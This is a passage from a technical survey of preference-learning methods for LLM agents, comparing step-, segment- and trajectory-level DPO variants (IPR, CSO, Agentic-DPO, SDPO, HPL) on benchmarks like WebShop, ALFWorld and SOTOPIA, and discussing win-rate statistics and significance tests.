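Because of this sampling, three rounds of IPR on WebShop took 5.3 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for ETO and 1 hour for fine-tuning. A faster option is to train a model to predict the step scores. Trained on 70,000 scored actions, such a model raised the WebShop score to 68.9, above ETO but below the 71.3 from fresh sampling. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) builds its step-level pairs in much the same way as IPR and adds pairs of action groups.

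### Checking whether a different action changes the outcome

IPR starts from expert trajectories, while *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the agent's own failed attempts, so its pairs cover states the agent reaches. In this method, critical step optimisation (CSO), a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternatives to each action in a failed attempt, then scores the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A turn becomes a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65.

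The method then checks the judge's opinion in the environment by replacing the original action with the alternative and letting the agent finish the task without further help. The alternative becomes the winner and the original action the loser only if the agent now succeeds. This also excludes expert actions that the agent can't follow up, which would be of little value to it.

Li and colleagues tested CSO on an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching the web and using other tools. They used 103 text-only questions from GAIA and 100 from XBench-DeepSearch. In the table, "judge only" means step-level DPO on the judge's scores, without the check.

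| Training after fine-tuning | GAIA (%) | XBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 23 |
| Rejection sampling | 34.9 | 20 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 22 |
| Step-level DPO, judge only | 38.9 | 25 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 24 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29 |

CSO leads IPR by about five questions on each test. The results are averages of three runs, but with so few questions it remains uncertain which method is better. CSO's gain over fine-tuning alone is better supported, at about 14 questions on GAIA.

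In an ablation, training on all 4,126 pairs that the judge selected gave 43.6 per cent on GAIA, while training on only the 671 that passed the check gave 49.5 per cent. Skipping the judge and checking alternatives directly gave 48.5 per cent from 1,967 pairs, so the judge seems to save work more than it improves quality. Li and colleagues report that their method needs supervision at only 16 per cent of steps. Since 671 is also 16 per cent of 4,126, this figure may be the share of the judge's candidates that passed the check, not a share of all turns.

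Playing candidates to the end took only moderately more tokens than relying on the judge alone. Beyond the attempts that all the methods have to collect, CSO used about 168 million tokens per round, compared with 141 million for step-level DPO with the judge only and 212 million for ETO, which needs complete expert attempts.

The check doesn't prove that the original action was wrong. Suppose the agent succeeds 30 per cent of the time from a given state, whichever reasonable action it takes. An alternative no better than the original then passes a single check 30 per cent of the time, and at least one of five such alternatives passes 83 per cent of the time. Replaying the original action as well would show whether it had been unlucky. The choice of judge also matters. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, accuracy on GAIA's easiest questions fell from 61.5 to 53.3 per cent, below IPR's 56.4.

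Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Skip?*, test both actions in the same way, by running each to the end of the task. Their agent has a library of skills, which are stored procedures or pieces of advice, and must decide when to use one. From a single state, they run one branch that uses the skill and another that skips it. They prefer a successful attempt to a failed one, prefer the shorter attempt if both succeed, and discard the pair if both fail. The loss covers only the first few turns after the branches split.

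These local pairs didn't work well alone. On ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, an agent trained only on pairs taken at skill calls succeeded on 80.5 per cent of tasks, but it called skills 4.29 times per task and only 41.7 per cent of the calls worked. An agent trained only on pairs of whole attempts succeeded on 75.0 per cent of tasks, and 75.4 per cent of its skill calls worked. Chen, Lin and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of pair. After three rounds, every skill call worked, and the agent's success rate was 7.8 percentage points higher than without skills.

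For safety, a rule can sometimes replace the playthrough. Lee and colleagues use formal rules to detect a violation, such as a tap left running. GPT-4o then identifies the responsible step and writes a hint. The researchers roll the simulator back to that step, let the agent try again with the hint, and remove the hint from the training text. On a household safety benchmark, the agent completed 28.1 per cent of tasks safely after training on the resulting pairs, compared with 21.9 per cent after fine-tuning and none after trajectory-level DPO. These percentages are consistent with a test of 32 tasks, in which case the lead over fine-tuning is only two tasks. In two tests with larger shifts in the objects, the method led fine-tuning by 0.8 and 3.5 points, while trajectory-level DPO stayed more than 20 points behind.

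### Agentic-DPO

Chen and Yuille's method, Agentic-DPO, assumes that the expert's action is right and that a different action in the same state is wrong, so it doesn't need to judge actions. It begins with supervised fine-tuning and keeps a frozen copy of the resulting model as the reference policy. In each of the five training rounds that follow, the current agent writes four possible actions for each sampled expert state, without carrying them out. The method discards actions that it can't parse and those equivalent to the expert's, such as the same tool call with its arguments in another order. Of the remaining actions, the one to which the agent assigns the highest probability becomes the loser. If none remains, the method skips that state for the round.

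For example, the expert in one τ-bench retail conversation looks up the customer Yusuf Rossi by name and postcode. Suppose that, in four attempts at this step, the agent makes the same call twice, asks for an order number once and tries to look up a product once. The method drops the two matching calls and pairs the expert's call with the more probable of the other two actions, so the loss targets a mistake the agent is likely to make.

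The weakness of this rule is that a different action is not always worse. Looking the customer up by email address might have worked just as well, but the method would still train the agent to avoid it.

Chen and Yuille add three features to keep training stable. They scale $\beta$ down for long actions, dividing it by the square root of the token count of the longer action in the pair. They also keep the fine-tuning loss on the expert's action as an "anchor", with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5:

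$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The third feature, policy-preserving augmentation, changes the format of an action but not the decision behind it. An agent's action is text, so a pair may differ in style as well as substance, and DPO can't distinguish the two. Chen and Yuille therefore write each pair in one of four formats, which vary the syntax of the tool call and the names of the tools. For instance, "find_user_id_by_name_zip" becomes "lookup_customer_by_name_zip" in both the instructions and the actions. Another version inserts a failed tool call into the history just before the expert's action, so the agent also trains on some states where it must recover from an error.

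Chen and Yuille compared the methods on τ-bench retail, using three sizes of Qwen3.5. The table shows success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs. "Reformatted" means fine-tuning with the varied formats but no pairs, and DFT is a form of fine-tuning with a modified loss.

| Method | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 18.0 ± 2.0 | 20.4 ± 2.1 | 21.7 ± 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning, reformatted | 22.1 ± 3.1 | 26.5 ± 3.2 | 23.8 ± 4.2 |
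| DFT | 25.4 ± 2.8 | 29.8 ± 2.1 | 33.0 ± 3.0 |
| ETO | 28.5 ± 2.2 | 32.6 ± 1.9 | 20.9 ± 11.8 |
| GRPO | 32.1 ± 1.9 | 35.4 ± 1.8 | 40.0 ± 2.5 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 ± 1.6 | 38.5 ± 1.4 | 41.4 ± 3.5 |

With the 9-billion-parameter model, Agentic-DPO's success rate was nearly double that of ordinary fine-tuning and about the same as GRPO's, with a 1.4-point difference that amounts to fewer than two of the 115 retail tasks. At the two smaller sizes, where ETO gave consistent results across runs, Agentic-DPO scored 6 to 7 points higher than ETO. DFT, which uses no losing actions, achieved more than half of Agentic-DPO's gain over ordinary fine-tuning at 9 billion parameters, so part of that gain is due to the weak baseline.

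The expert data are the benchmark's released retail trajectories, and the tests use its released retail tasks. If the two overlap, the scores overstate how well the trained agents would handle new requests.

On Mind2Web, Agentic-DPO raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average step success to 64.4 per cent, compared with 45.6 for fine-tuning and 56.8 for ETO. This test suits the method particularly well, because Mind2Web also asks for one action at a time after a correct history. Chen and Yuille also trained the model on a separate collection of tool-use examples and tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard without further training. Agentic-DPO scored 57.2 per cent on requests from real users, slightly above the original model's 56.1, whereas fine-tuning lowered the score to 51.5.

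The ablations use StableToolBench, which is scored by the share of single tool calls that match the expert's. The altered version of the benchmark changes details such as tool names and descriptions. These figures are for the 2-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Standard (%) | Altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.1 | 52.3 |
| Fine-tuning, reformatted | 83.4 | 81.1 |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 85.5 |
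| No initial fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No anchor | 72.5 | 68.2 |
| No reformatting | 88.0 | 76.6 |

Without the initial fine-tuning, the agent never learned the required format, and the parser rejected every action. Reformatting made little difference on the standard test but added 9 points on the altered one. Reformatting without any pairs accounts for 26 of the 34 points gained over ordinary fine-tuning on the standard test. The contribution of the pairs on the altered test is less certain, because a separate breakdown by type of alteration puts reformatted fine-tuning at about 61 per cent instead of 81, which would make Agentic-DPO's lead much larger.

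The anchor is a safeguard, but it also trains the model to copy the expert. Chen and Yuille show that, when training begins, the step-level loss and the fine-tuning loss push the model in the same direction, with strengths of $\beta/2$ and $\lambda$. With their values of $\beta = 0.008$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the anchor's push is 125 times as strong. Some of the improvement over reformatted fine-tuning may therefore come from five more rounds of copying the expert. A run with the same extra fine-tuning and no pairs would test this.

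Sampling two to four actions instead of one improved accuracy, but sampling more than that brought little further benefit. The 9-billion-parameter model reached its best score after one round, while the smallest model needed several rounds and then began to overfit. Agentic-DPO with a quarter of the expert data matched reformatted fine-tuning on all of it.

Its main advantage over GRPO is speed. A step takes 1.6 times as long as a fine-tuning step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO. Chen and Yuille attribute the 1.6 ratio to processing two actions instead of one, so it may not include the time spent sampling the four candidates. The trade-off is that the method learns only at states the expert visited. The inserted tool errors widen this range a little, but they are artificial, whereas CSO uses mistakes the agent actually made.

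Training on step-level pairs can also prepare an agent for online reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, *Thomson* (2026) uses pairs at pivotal decisions to familiarise a research agent with its tools and to correct habits such as inventing sources. The two kinds of training are mathematically close. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies GRPO to attempts that branch from a shared history, and proves that, under a simplifying assumption, the resulting update has the same form as step-level DPO, with a different weight on each comparison.

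### Choosing actions at run time

Step-level DPO can also train a separate model to score the agent's actions, leaving the agent unchanged. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer with 1.3 billion parameters in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*. At each turn the agent writes five possible actions and takes the one with the highest score, which is the action's scaled log-ratio. All five actions are for the same state, so ranking them by log-ratio should rank them by $Q$.

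The training pairs come from Monte Carlo tree search. The search repeatedly picks a promising state, tries several actions from it, plays each attempt to the end and passes the final reward back up the branch. After up to 30 repetitions, each action has an estimated value. The researchers follow the best attempt through the tree and, at each turn, pair its action with the lowest-valued alternative. The search requires returning to earlier states, but only while collecting data, because the agent makes a single attempt at run time.

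The table gives mean rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 100 test tasks in each environment. The agent is Phi-3-mini, a now outdated model with 3.8 billion parameters. In "best of five", the agent makes five complete attempts at each task, and only the one with the highest true reward counts.

| Method | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.44 | 0.23 |
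| ETO | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Best of five | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Step-level scorer | 0.61 | 0.35 |

On WebShop, the scorer beat the best of five complete attempts, probably because it can correct a poor choice before later actions depend on it. The comparison with ETO is less fair, since ETO's agent writes only one action per turn. Training the same scorer on whole trajectories gives a fairer test of step-level pairs. With five candidates per turn, the trajectory-trained scorer reached 0.50 on WebShop, 0.11 below the step-level scorer, and raising the number of candidates to seven hardly changed the gap.

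On new tasks, the scorer agreed with the search's preferences 83 per cent of the time on WebShop and 67 per cent on HotpotQA, where the reward is only 0 or 1. Its errors do less harm here than in ETO's step-level test, because a bad score can only lead to the wrong choice among five actions the agent proposed, and can't damage the agent's ability to write valid actions.

The scorer also helps models that Zhai and colleagues couldn't train. With the scorer built from Phi-3-mini's attempts, GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.49 to 0.64 on WebShop, and GPT-4-turbo from 0.58 to 0.64. These gains were smaller than Phi-3-mini's own, which is unsurprising because stronger models reach states and propose actions that the scorer hasn't seen.

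## Comparing groups of actions

Comparing whole attempts is coarse because one verdict covers every turn, but comparing single actions is noisy because one action often changes the chance of success only slightly. Suppose three actions in a row each raise that chance by 10 percentage points, starting near 50 per cent. If a method estimates the effect from five sampled continuations on each side of the comparison, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 32 points. That is about three times the effect of a single action, but close to the 30-point effect of all three.

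Group-level methods compare runs of several actions, usually starting from the same state. The telescoping argument for whole trajectories also works for part of one. If the agent's actions determine the next state, the optimal policy's log-ratios from turn $i$ to turn $j$ add up to

$$\sum_{t=i}^{j}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_{t=i}^{j}r_t+V(s_{j+1})-V(s_i)$$

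Two groups that start from the same state share $V(s_i)$, so it cancels. The winner should therefore be the group with the higher sum of any reward earned along the way and the value of the state in which it ends.

### Finding the faulty message in a conversation

Kong, Ma and colleagues developed segment-level DPO (SDPO) for the conversations in SOTOPIA. In one of their examples, the agent plays Isabelle, who wants to persuade Amara to go camping for the weekend. Amara would rather stay in the city. Isabelle suggests a campsite nearby, Amara objects again, and they settle on a hotel near a park. The conversation scores 2 out of 10 for achieving Isabelle's goal.

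SDPO turns a conversation like this into a preference pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the conversation, which qualifies because its goal score is below 7, and picks a message by the agent that mattered to the goal and could have been better. Here it picks the campsite suggestion, Isabelle's first message after Amara's objection.
2. The agent restarts from just before that message and plays out five new conversations. The best one becomes the winner if it improves on the original. In this case Isabelle accepts the park but proposes a single night's camping as a trial, and her goal score rises to 6.
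3. GPT-4o marks the part of the new conversation that earned the higher score, starting from the new message. SDPO pairs it with an equally long stretch of the original and drops the rest, such as closing pleasantries.

The lengths count both speakers' messages. Of the 1,019 segments, 909 are three messages long, two by the agent and the partner's reply in between. Three of the researchers checked GPT-4o's choice of faulty message in 40 pairs. On average, they judged it correct in 27 cases, wrong in 2 and unclear in 11. The unclear choices were usually reasonable but might not have been the best ones.

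Restarting late also reduces the effect of luck, since the partner has fewer chances to behave differently in the two conversations. Some luck remains, because choosing the best of five conversations also favours those in which the partner happened to be cooperative.

### Why the segments have equal lengths

SDPO borrows its derivation from DMPO, in which every turn contributes the same constant, $\beta\log Z$. If both segments have the same number of turns, the constants cancel without any length normalisation. With $e$ as the faulty turn, $k$ as the number of agent turns in each segment and $\rho_t$ as the log-ratio of the action in turn $t$, the loss is

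$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=e}^{e+k-1}\big(\rho_t^{w}-\rho_t^{l}\big)\right)\right]$$

This derivation, which Kong and colleagues call rigorous, seems to have a gap. In DMPO, the visit frequency for a turn depends on every action up to that turn. Adding up the frequencies over a segment with three agent turns should therefore count the first log-ratio three times, the second twice and the third once, but SDPO's loss counts each once. The telescoping argument does lead to equal weights, without requiring equal lengths.

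Equal lengths still help in practice, because they prevent the surplus of downward pushes that seems to have broken the models trained on longer losing segments. Kong and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that SDPO chooses the losing segment by length alone, so the segment may include harmless messages or leave out later mistakes.

Later work has cut trajectories in similar ways. *DynSess* (2026), on role-playing agents, compares multi-turn segments that follow the same history and leaves the simulated user's words out of the loss. *When and What to Teach* (2026) trains web agents on trimmed trajectories and averages the log-probabilities over the turns, so the total doesn't grow with trajectory length.

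### Results in SOTOPIA

The table gives goal scores out of 10 for agents built on Llama-3.1-8B, with three conversation partners. The last column averages the goal and relationship scores over all three. "Winners only" means fine-tuning on SDPO's winning conversations, and turn-level DPO trains only on the first message that differs.

| Method | With itself | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o-mini | Overall average |
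|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 7.81 | 7.53 | 7.18 | 5.16 |
| Winners only | 7.76 | 7.65 | 7.18 | 5.17 |
| Turn-level DPO | 7.95 | 7.80 | 7.32 | 5.34 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 7.38 | 5.45 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 7.41 | 5.43 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.53 | 5.63 |

SDPO has the highest goal score with every partner, and the same is true with Mistral in the two settings tested. Its lead over ETO is 0.27 points when the agent talks to itself, but only 0.11 with GPT-4o and 0.15 with GPT-4o-mini. Both speakers have had the same training in the first case, so some of the larger lead may come from a more accommodating partner. The results come from a single test run. A further concern is that GPT-4o helped choose the training segments and also provides ratings that SOTOPIA's scores rely on.

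On SOTOPIA's harder tasks, SDPO, which compares segments of conversations, averaged 4.44. Turn-level DPO, which compares single messages, averaged 4.23, and ETO, which compares whole conversations, averaged 4.20. Comparing segments therefore still had an advantage over comparing single messages on these tasks, but comparing whole conversations did not.

The best evidence for shortening the training segments comes from an ablation on the same resampled conversations. Training on everything after the faulty message gave a goal score of 8.19 when the agent talked to itself. Keeping only the first three messages raised the score to 8.40, and keeping five gave 8.34. Letting GPT-4o choose the length gave 8.56, but it chose three messages for 89 per cent of the pairs. The 0.16-point gain over always keeping three would have to come from the other 110 pairs, so chance is a plausible explanation.

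Higher-scoring winning conversations don't explain SDPO's lead. ETO trained on the best of five conversations sampled from the beginning, and these had higher goal scores than the best of five sampled from the faulty message, which SDPO used, yet ETO did worse. Winners from GPT-4-turbo also scored higher than the agent's own, but training on them lowered the agent's goal score in conversations with itself from 8.42 to 8.11 and made no real difference in conversations with GPT-4o. The agent assigned GPT-4-turbo's segments a much lower probability than the losing ones, which may be why they helped less.

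Kong and colleagues also tracked the probabilities during training and found that turn-level DPO widened the gap between the winning and losing first messages but hardly changed the gap in later turns. An agent can therefore learn to propose a trial night of camping without learning how to follow it up.

### Dividing a task into subtasks

Household tasks have a more obvious structure than conversations. To fetch an apple from a fridge, an agent has to go to the fridge, open it and take the apple, and none of these actions achieves much alone. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* introduced hierarchical preference learning (HPL), which divides an expert trajectory into groups of actions and compares each with a worse group.

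The researchers tried four ways of dividing a trajectory. The first cuts it into three equal parts and the second into groups of three actions, both regardless of content. The third starts a new group wherever the fine-tuned agent is unusually uncertain about its next action, and the fourth uses GPT-4o to identify subtasks. For each expert group, the fine-tuned agent then generates a losing group of the same length from the same starting state.

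HPL scores a group much as IPR scores an action, by averaging the final rewards of several continuations. In the paper's example, the task is to put a clean apple in the fridge, and the group is going to the sink and washing the apple. Two of three continuations succeed, and one fails because the agent forgets to open the fridge, so the group scores 0.67. This score fits the telescoping argument well because it measures how well this agent tends to do from the state at the end of the group.

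HPL adds four losses with equal weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HPL}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}$$

The first is the fine-tuning loss, the second is DPO on whole trajectories and the third is IPR's step-level loss. Only the group loss changes its data during training, in three phases:

1. The agent trains on short groups in which the expert's group scores far higher than the losing one.
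2. Training adds short groups with a smaller gap in score and medium-length groups with a large gap.
3. Training uses all the groups, including long ones that are hard to tell apart.

In ALFWorld, the boundaries between short, medium and long groups are at three and six actions. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rates in ALFWorld and mean rewards in the other two environments.

| Method | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | WebShop | InterCodeSQL |
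|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67.1 | 76.1 | 60.5 | 66.9 |
| ETO | 70.0 | 76.9 | 61.6 | 68.6 |
| IPR | 72.9 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 69.2 |
| HPL, three equal parts | 78.6 | 76.1 | 61.8 | 69.7 |
| HPL, groups of three | 88.6 | 76.9 | 62.2 | 69.9 |
| HPL, cuts at uncertainty | 81.4 | 83.6 | 62.5 | 69.3 |
| HPL, GPT-4o's subtasks | 83.6 | 86.6 | 62.6 | 70.6 |
| The same, without phases | 75.7 | 82.8 | 62.1 | 69.7 |

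HPL's gains are large only in ALFWorld. With GPT-4o's subtasks, it completed 233 of the 274 seen and unseen tasks, compared with 206 for IPR, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In WebShop, HPL leads IPR by 0.7 points. A typical WebShop purchase takes about five turns, so a group of actions differs little in length from a single action or a whole attempt.

The training phases account for more of HPL's ALFWorld gain than the groups themselves. Without the phases, HPL completed 217 tasks, so 16 of the 27 extra tasks depend on the order of training. Meaningful subtasks seem to help most in new rooms, where the two mechanical divisions did no better than IPR. But with a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, dividing trajectories into three equal parts worked as well in new rooms as using GPT-4o's subtasks.

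The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with each of the three DPO losses removed in turn. Each removal lowered performance, and removing the group loss lowered it by far the most in every environment. The test doesn't show how well the group loss would work without the other two.

Their theoretical argument is weaker. It shows that the error from ignoring what happens after a group shrinks as the group gets longer, and that splitting a trajectory into groups reduces variance. But the variance result assumes that groups from the same trajectory are independent, even though each starts in the state where the previous one ended. The bound on the error is also loose. With their $\beta$ of 0.3, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it falls below 0.1 only for groups of at least 39 actions, and their ALFWorld attempts stop at 30 actions.

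Groups take less time to score than single steps. For the smaller model in ALFWorld, collecting the group pairs took 3 hours 21 minutes, compared with 6 hours 13 minutes for the step-level pairs and 1 hour 7 minutes for whole trajectories. But the full method uses all three kinds, so its data collection would take nearly 11 hours if the stages ran one after another. *Skill or Skip?*, which studies agents with stored skills, combines two levels more simply, by putting both kinds of pair in one dataset and applying the same DPO loss to each.

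### Matching states across unequal attempts

SDPO and HPL can compare groups of equal length because they generate one group of actions from a state on the other's path. For two complete attempts, which may differ in length, the method in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* matches similar states and compares the actions taken there, pair by pair.

The method trains the planner in a system that answers questions with tools such as web search and Python. The planner makes four attempts at each question. Each attempt scores 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus up to 0.05 for tool calls and up to 0.05 for turns. The highest-scoring attempt becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. When all four attempts fail, a shorter attempt can therefore become the winner over a longer one.

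The method then matches each state in the winning attempt to the most similar state in the losing one. The similarity score counts whether the actions match, whether the tools match and how many words the stored memories share. Matches must keep the order of events, so a later winning state can't go with an earlier losing state than its predecessor did. If $A$ is the set of matched turns, the loss is

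$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(i,j)\in A}(1-p_{ij})^{c}\log p_{ij}\right],\qquad p_{ij}=\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_i^{w}-\rho_j^{l})\big)$$

The factor $(1-p_{ij})^c$, with $c=2$, reduces the weight of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The training objective adds this loss to a DPO loss on whole trajectories, which includes the same factor.

Matching avoids the padding needed to line up two attempts by position. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* describes this problem in phone agents, where some positions contain only placeholders. The paper's loss function gives less weight to those positions and more to steps that reflect the user's attitude to privacy.

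However, the partition functions in a matched pair don't cancel, because the two states are similar but not identical. Telescoping doesn't remove them either, because the loss treats each pair separately. Suppose the winner takes a routine action that leaves the state's value at 0.9. In the matched state, the loser partly repairs an earlier mistake and raises the value from 0.1 to 0.3. The optimal policy's scaled log-ratios are 0 for the winner's action and 0.2 for the loser's, but the loss pushes the winner's above the loser's. The paper's proof that DPO and GRPO updates share a direction covers only whole trajectories.

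The reported gains are nonetheless large. The table shows percentage accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Bamboogle and 2Wiki require the agent to combine facts from several searches, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 60.0 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 61.6 | 61.5 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| With matched states | 76.0 | 76.0 | 36.2 | 43.3 |
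| With matched states and the factor | 81.6 | 81.5 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

Adding matched states raised accuracy by 13 to 15 points on all four tests, so the denser comparison probably helps in this system. Whether the gain comes from the matching itself is less clear, because the researchers didn't test step-level or segment-level DPO, or matching by position. They also limited training attempts to three turns, which leaves at most three matched pairs per comparison. The agents had up to ten turns at test time, but the method hasn't yet been tried with long training attempts, where matching would be most useful.

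The extra gain from the factor is puzzling. If the loss uses the paper's $\beta$ of 0.001, as the formulas indicate, even a difference of 100 between two log-ratios gives $p_{ij}=0.52$. Almost every pair then counts as equally hard, and the factor reduces all their updates to about 60 per cent of their former size instead of giving the difficult ones more weight. The results are also sensitive to settings. Halving the weight of the matched loss lowered accuracy on Bamboogle from 81.6 to 67.2 per cent, and raising $c$ to 5 lowered it to 75.2. The paper reports no spread over repeated runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

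### One task under five methods

Suppose an agent has to wash a mug and put it in the cupboard. A winning attempt and a losing attempt both take six turns and begin with the same two actions. In the third turn of the losing attempt, the agent goes straight to the cupboard with the dirty mug.

The table shows which actions each method makes more probable ("up") or less probable ("down"). Each action includes the agent's reasoning, and every method leaves out the environment's replies. "Cancels" means the same action in the same state appears on both sides of the comparison, and a dash means the action isn't in the loss.

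| Attempt and turn | Action | Whole attempts | Single actions | SDPO | HPL's group loss | Matched states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, 1 | Go to the table | cancels | – | – | cancels | cancels |
| Both, 2 | Take the mug | cancels | – | – | cancels | cancels |
| Winner, 3 | Go to the sink | up | up | up | up | up |
| Winner, 4 | Wash the mug | up | – | up | up | up |
| Winner, 5 | Go to the cupboard | up | – | – | up | up |
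| Winner, 6 | Put the mug in the cupboard | up | – | – | up | up |
| Loser, 3 | Go to the cupboard | down | down | down | down | down, three times |
| Loser, 4 | Put the mug in the cupboard | down | – | down | down | down |
| Loser, 5 | Look around the room | down | – | – | – | – |
| Loser, 6 | Report that the task is done | down | – | – | – | – |

The single-action column assumes that the method covers only the third turn. Such a method corrects the mistake but doesn't teach the agent to wash the mug once it reaches the sink. SDPO covers both actions and leaves out the losing trajectory's aimless last two turns, which trajectory-level DPO penalises as heavily as the original mistake.

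The HPL column is for three groups of two actions: fetching the mug, washing it and putting it away. HPL samples a fresh losing group for each, so the column also depends on the agent repeating the first two actions correctly and then making the same mistake with the dirty mug. For the third group, the agent starts at the sink with a clean mug, a state that the losing attempt never reached. If it then leaves the mug on the table, HPL penalises that error too, although neither attempt contains it.

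In the last column, the similarity score favours matching actions, so the winner's fifth turn would probably be paired with the loser's third. The winner's third and fourth turns would be paired with that same losing turn, so the loss lowers that turn's probability three times. The loss then raises the probability of going to the cupboard when the mug is clean and lowers it when the mug is dirty. That is the right distinction, but the two actions are worded almost identically, and Razin and colleagues found that training on similar outputs can lower the winner's probability as well as the loser's.

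## Counting wins, losses and ties against a baseline

Most of the results so far are averages over a test set. An average can't show whether an agent is slightly better on every task, or much better on a few and worse on the rest. Some papers therefore compare the trained agent with a baseline task by task. The baseline is often the fine-tuned model that preference training started from. Both agents attempt the same test tasks, and each task counts as a win, a loss or a tie for the trained agent.

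### Where ties come from

When the environment gives each attempt a reward, the attempt with the higher reward can be counted as the win. Where no program can check the outcome, a judge, usually another language model, reads both attempts and picks the better one. The judge may compare whole conversations or single turns, as in the win rates by turn for the training method REFUEL.

When the reward is 0 or 1, as in ALFWorld, two agents tie on every task that both solve or both fail. Graded rewards produce fewer ties, but two WebShop agents still tie when they buy the same product with the same options. With a judge, two attempts tie if the judge is allowed to call them equal and does so, or if its verdict changes on a second reading.

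Researchers can also count two rewards as a tie when they differ by less than a small tolerance. This removes trivial wins, but it can change the result. Suppose an agent wins 70 of 200 WebShop tasks, loses 50 and ties 80. If 30 of the wins and only 5 of the losses are by less than 0.05, a tolerance of 0.05 leaves 40 wins, 45 losses and 115 ties, which puts the agent behind the baseline. Researchers therefore need to choose the tolerance before they see the results.

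### Four win rates from one result

Even without a tolerance, those 70 wins, 50 losses and 80 ties give four different win rates.

| How ties count | Calculation | Agent (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As nothing | 70 / 200 | 35 | 25 |
| As half a win | (70 + 40) / 200 | 55 | 45 |
| As a win | (70 + 80) / 200 | 75 | 65 |
| Left out | 70 / 120 | 58 | 42 |

Counting ties as half a win is the easiest rule to interpret, because 50 per cent always means that the agents are level. If ties score zero, an agent can lead with a win rate of 35 per cent. If they count as wins, both agents can have rates well above 50 per cent. Leaving ties out keeps 50 per cent as the midpoint but hides how rarely the agents differ. For example, 7 wins, 5 losses and 188 ties give a win rate of 58 per cent.

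### Whether the lead could be chance

The sign test asks how often a lead this large would arise if each agent were equally likely to win any task that isn't a tie. With $W$ wins, $L$ losses and $n=W+L$, and with $W$ the larger number, the two-sided probability is

$$p=2\sum_{k=W}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^{n}}$$

For 70 wins and 50 losses, $p$ is about 0.08, which is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The agent would have needed 72 wins to 48. An interval gives much the same answer. If ties count as half and $T$ of the $N$ tasks are ties, the approximate 95 per cent interval for the win rate is

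$$\frac{W+T/2}{N}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{2N}\sqrt{W+L-\frac{(W-L)^2}{N}}$$

Here it runs from 49.7 to 60.3 per cent, so it just includes 50.

For rewards of 0 or 1, researchers often use McNemar's test, which makes the same comparison using a convenient approximation. The test requires knowing which tasks each agent solved, not just the two success rates. On ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks, for example, Song and colleagues' ETO agent solved 97 and the fine-tuned agent solved 90. ETO therefore had 7 more wins than losses, but the split could be 7 to 0 ($p=0.016$), which would be good evidence of an improvement, or 27 to 20 ($p=0.38$), which would be almost no evidence.

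### More wins but a lower mean reward

With graded rewards, an agent can win more tasks than it loses and still have a lower mean reward than the baseline. Suppose each of the 70 wins comes from choosing one more correct option, which raises the reward by 0.2, and each of the 50 losses comes from running out of turns before buying anything, which lowers it by 0.5. The wins add 14 to the total reward and the losses subtract 25. The mean reward therefore falls by 0.055, or 5.5 points on a scale of 100, while the win rate is still 55 per cent.

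The fall in mean reward is also better supported than the lead in wins. It is about 2.9 times its standard error, so it would rarely happen by chance. The sign test does not detect it because it does not take into account the size of each difference. A test that does would detect it. One such test randomly swaps the two agents' rewards within each task and recalculates the mean difference, many times over.

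This conflict can't arise when rewards are 0 or 1, because every win then raises the reward by as much as every loss lowers it. It matters most where some failures are more serious than others. A shopper might accept occasional failed purchases in exchange for better choices elsewhere, but someone running an automated service might not.

### Three tie rules on the same judgments

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*, report win rates under three of the four rules. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to ask a user questions about a scientific diagram until it could write a full description. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO, ordinary online GRPO and an offline version of GRPO that learns from stored questions. Two image generators then drew each description, and human reviewers and GPT-5 compared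 the drawings in pairs.

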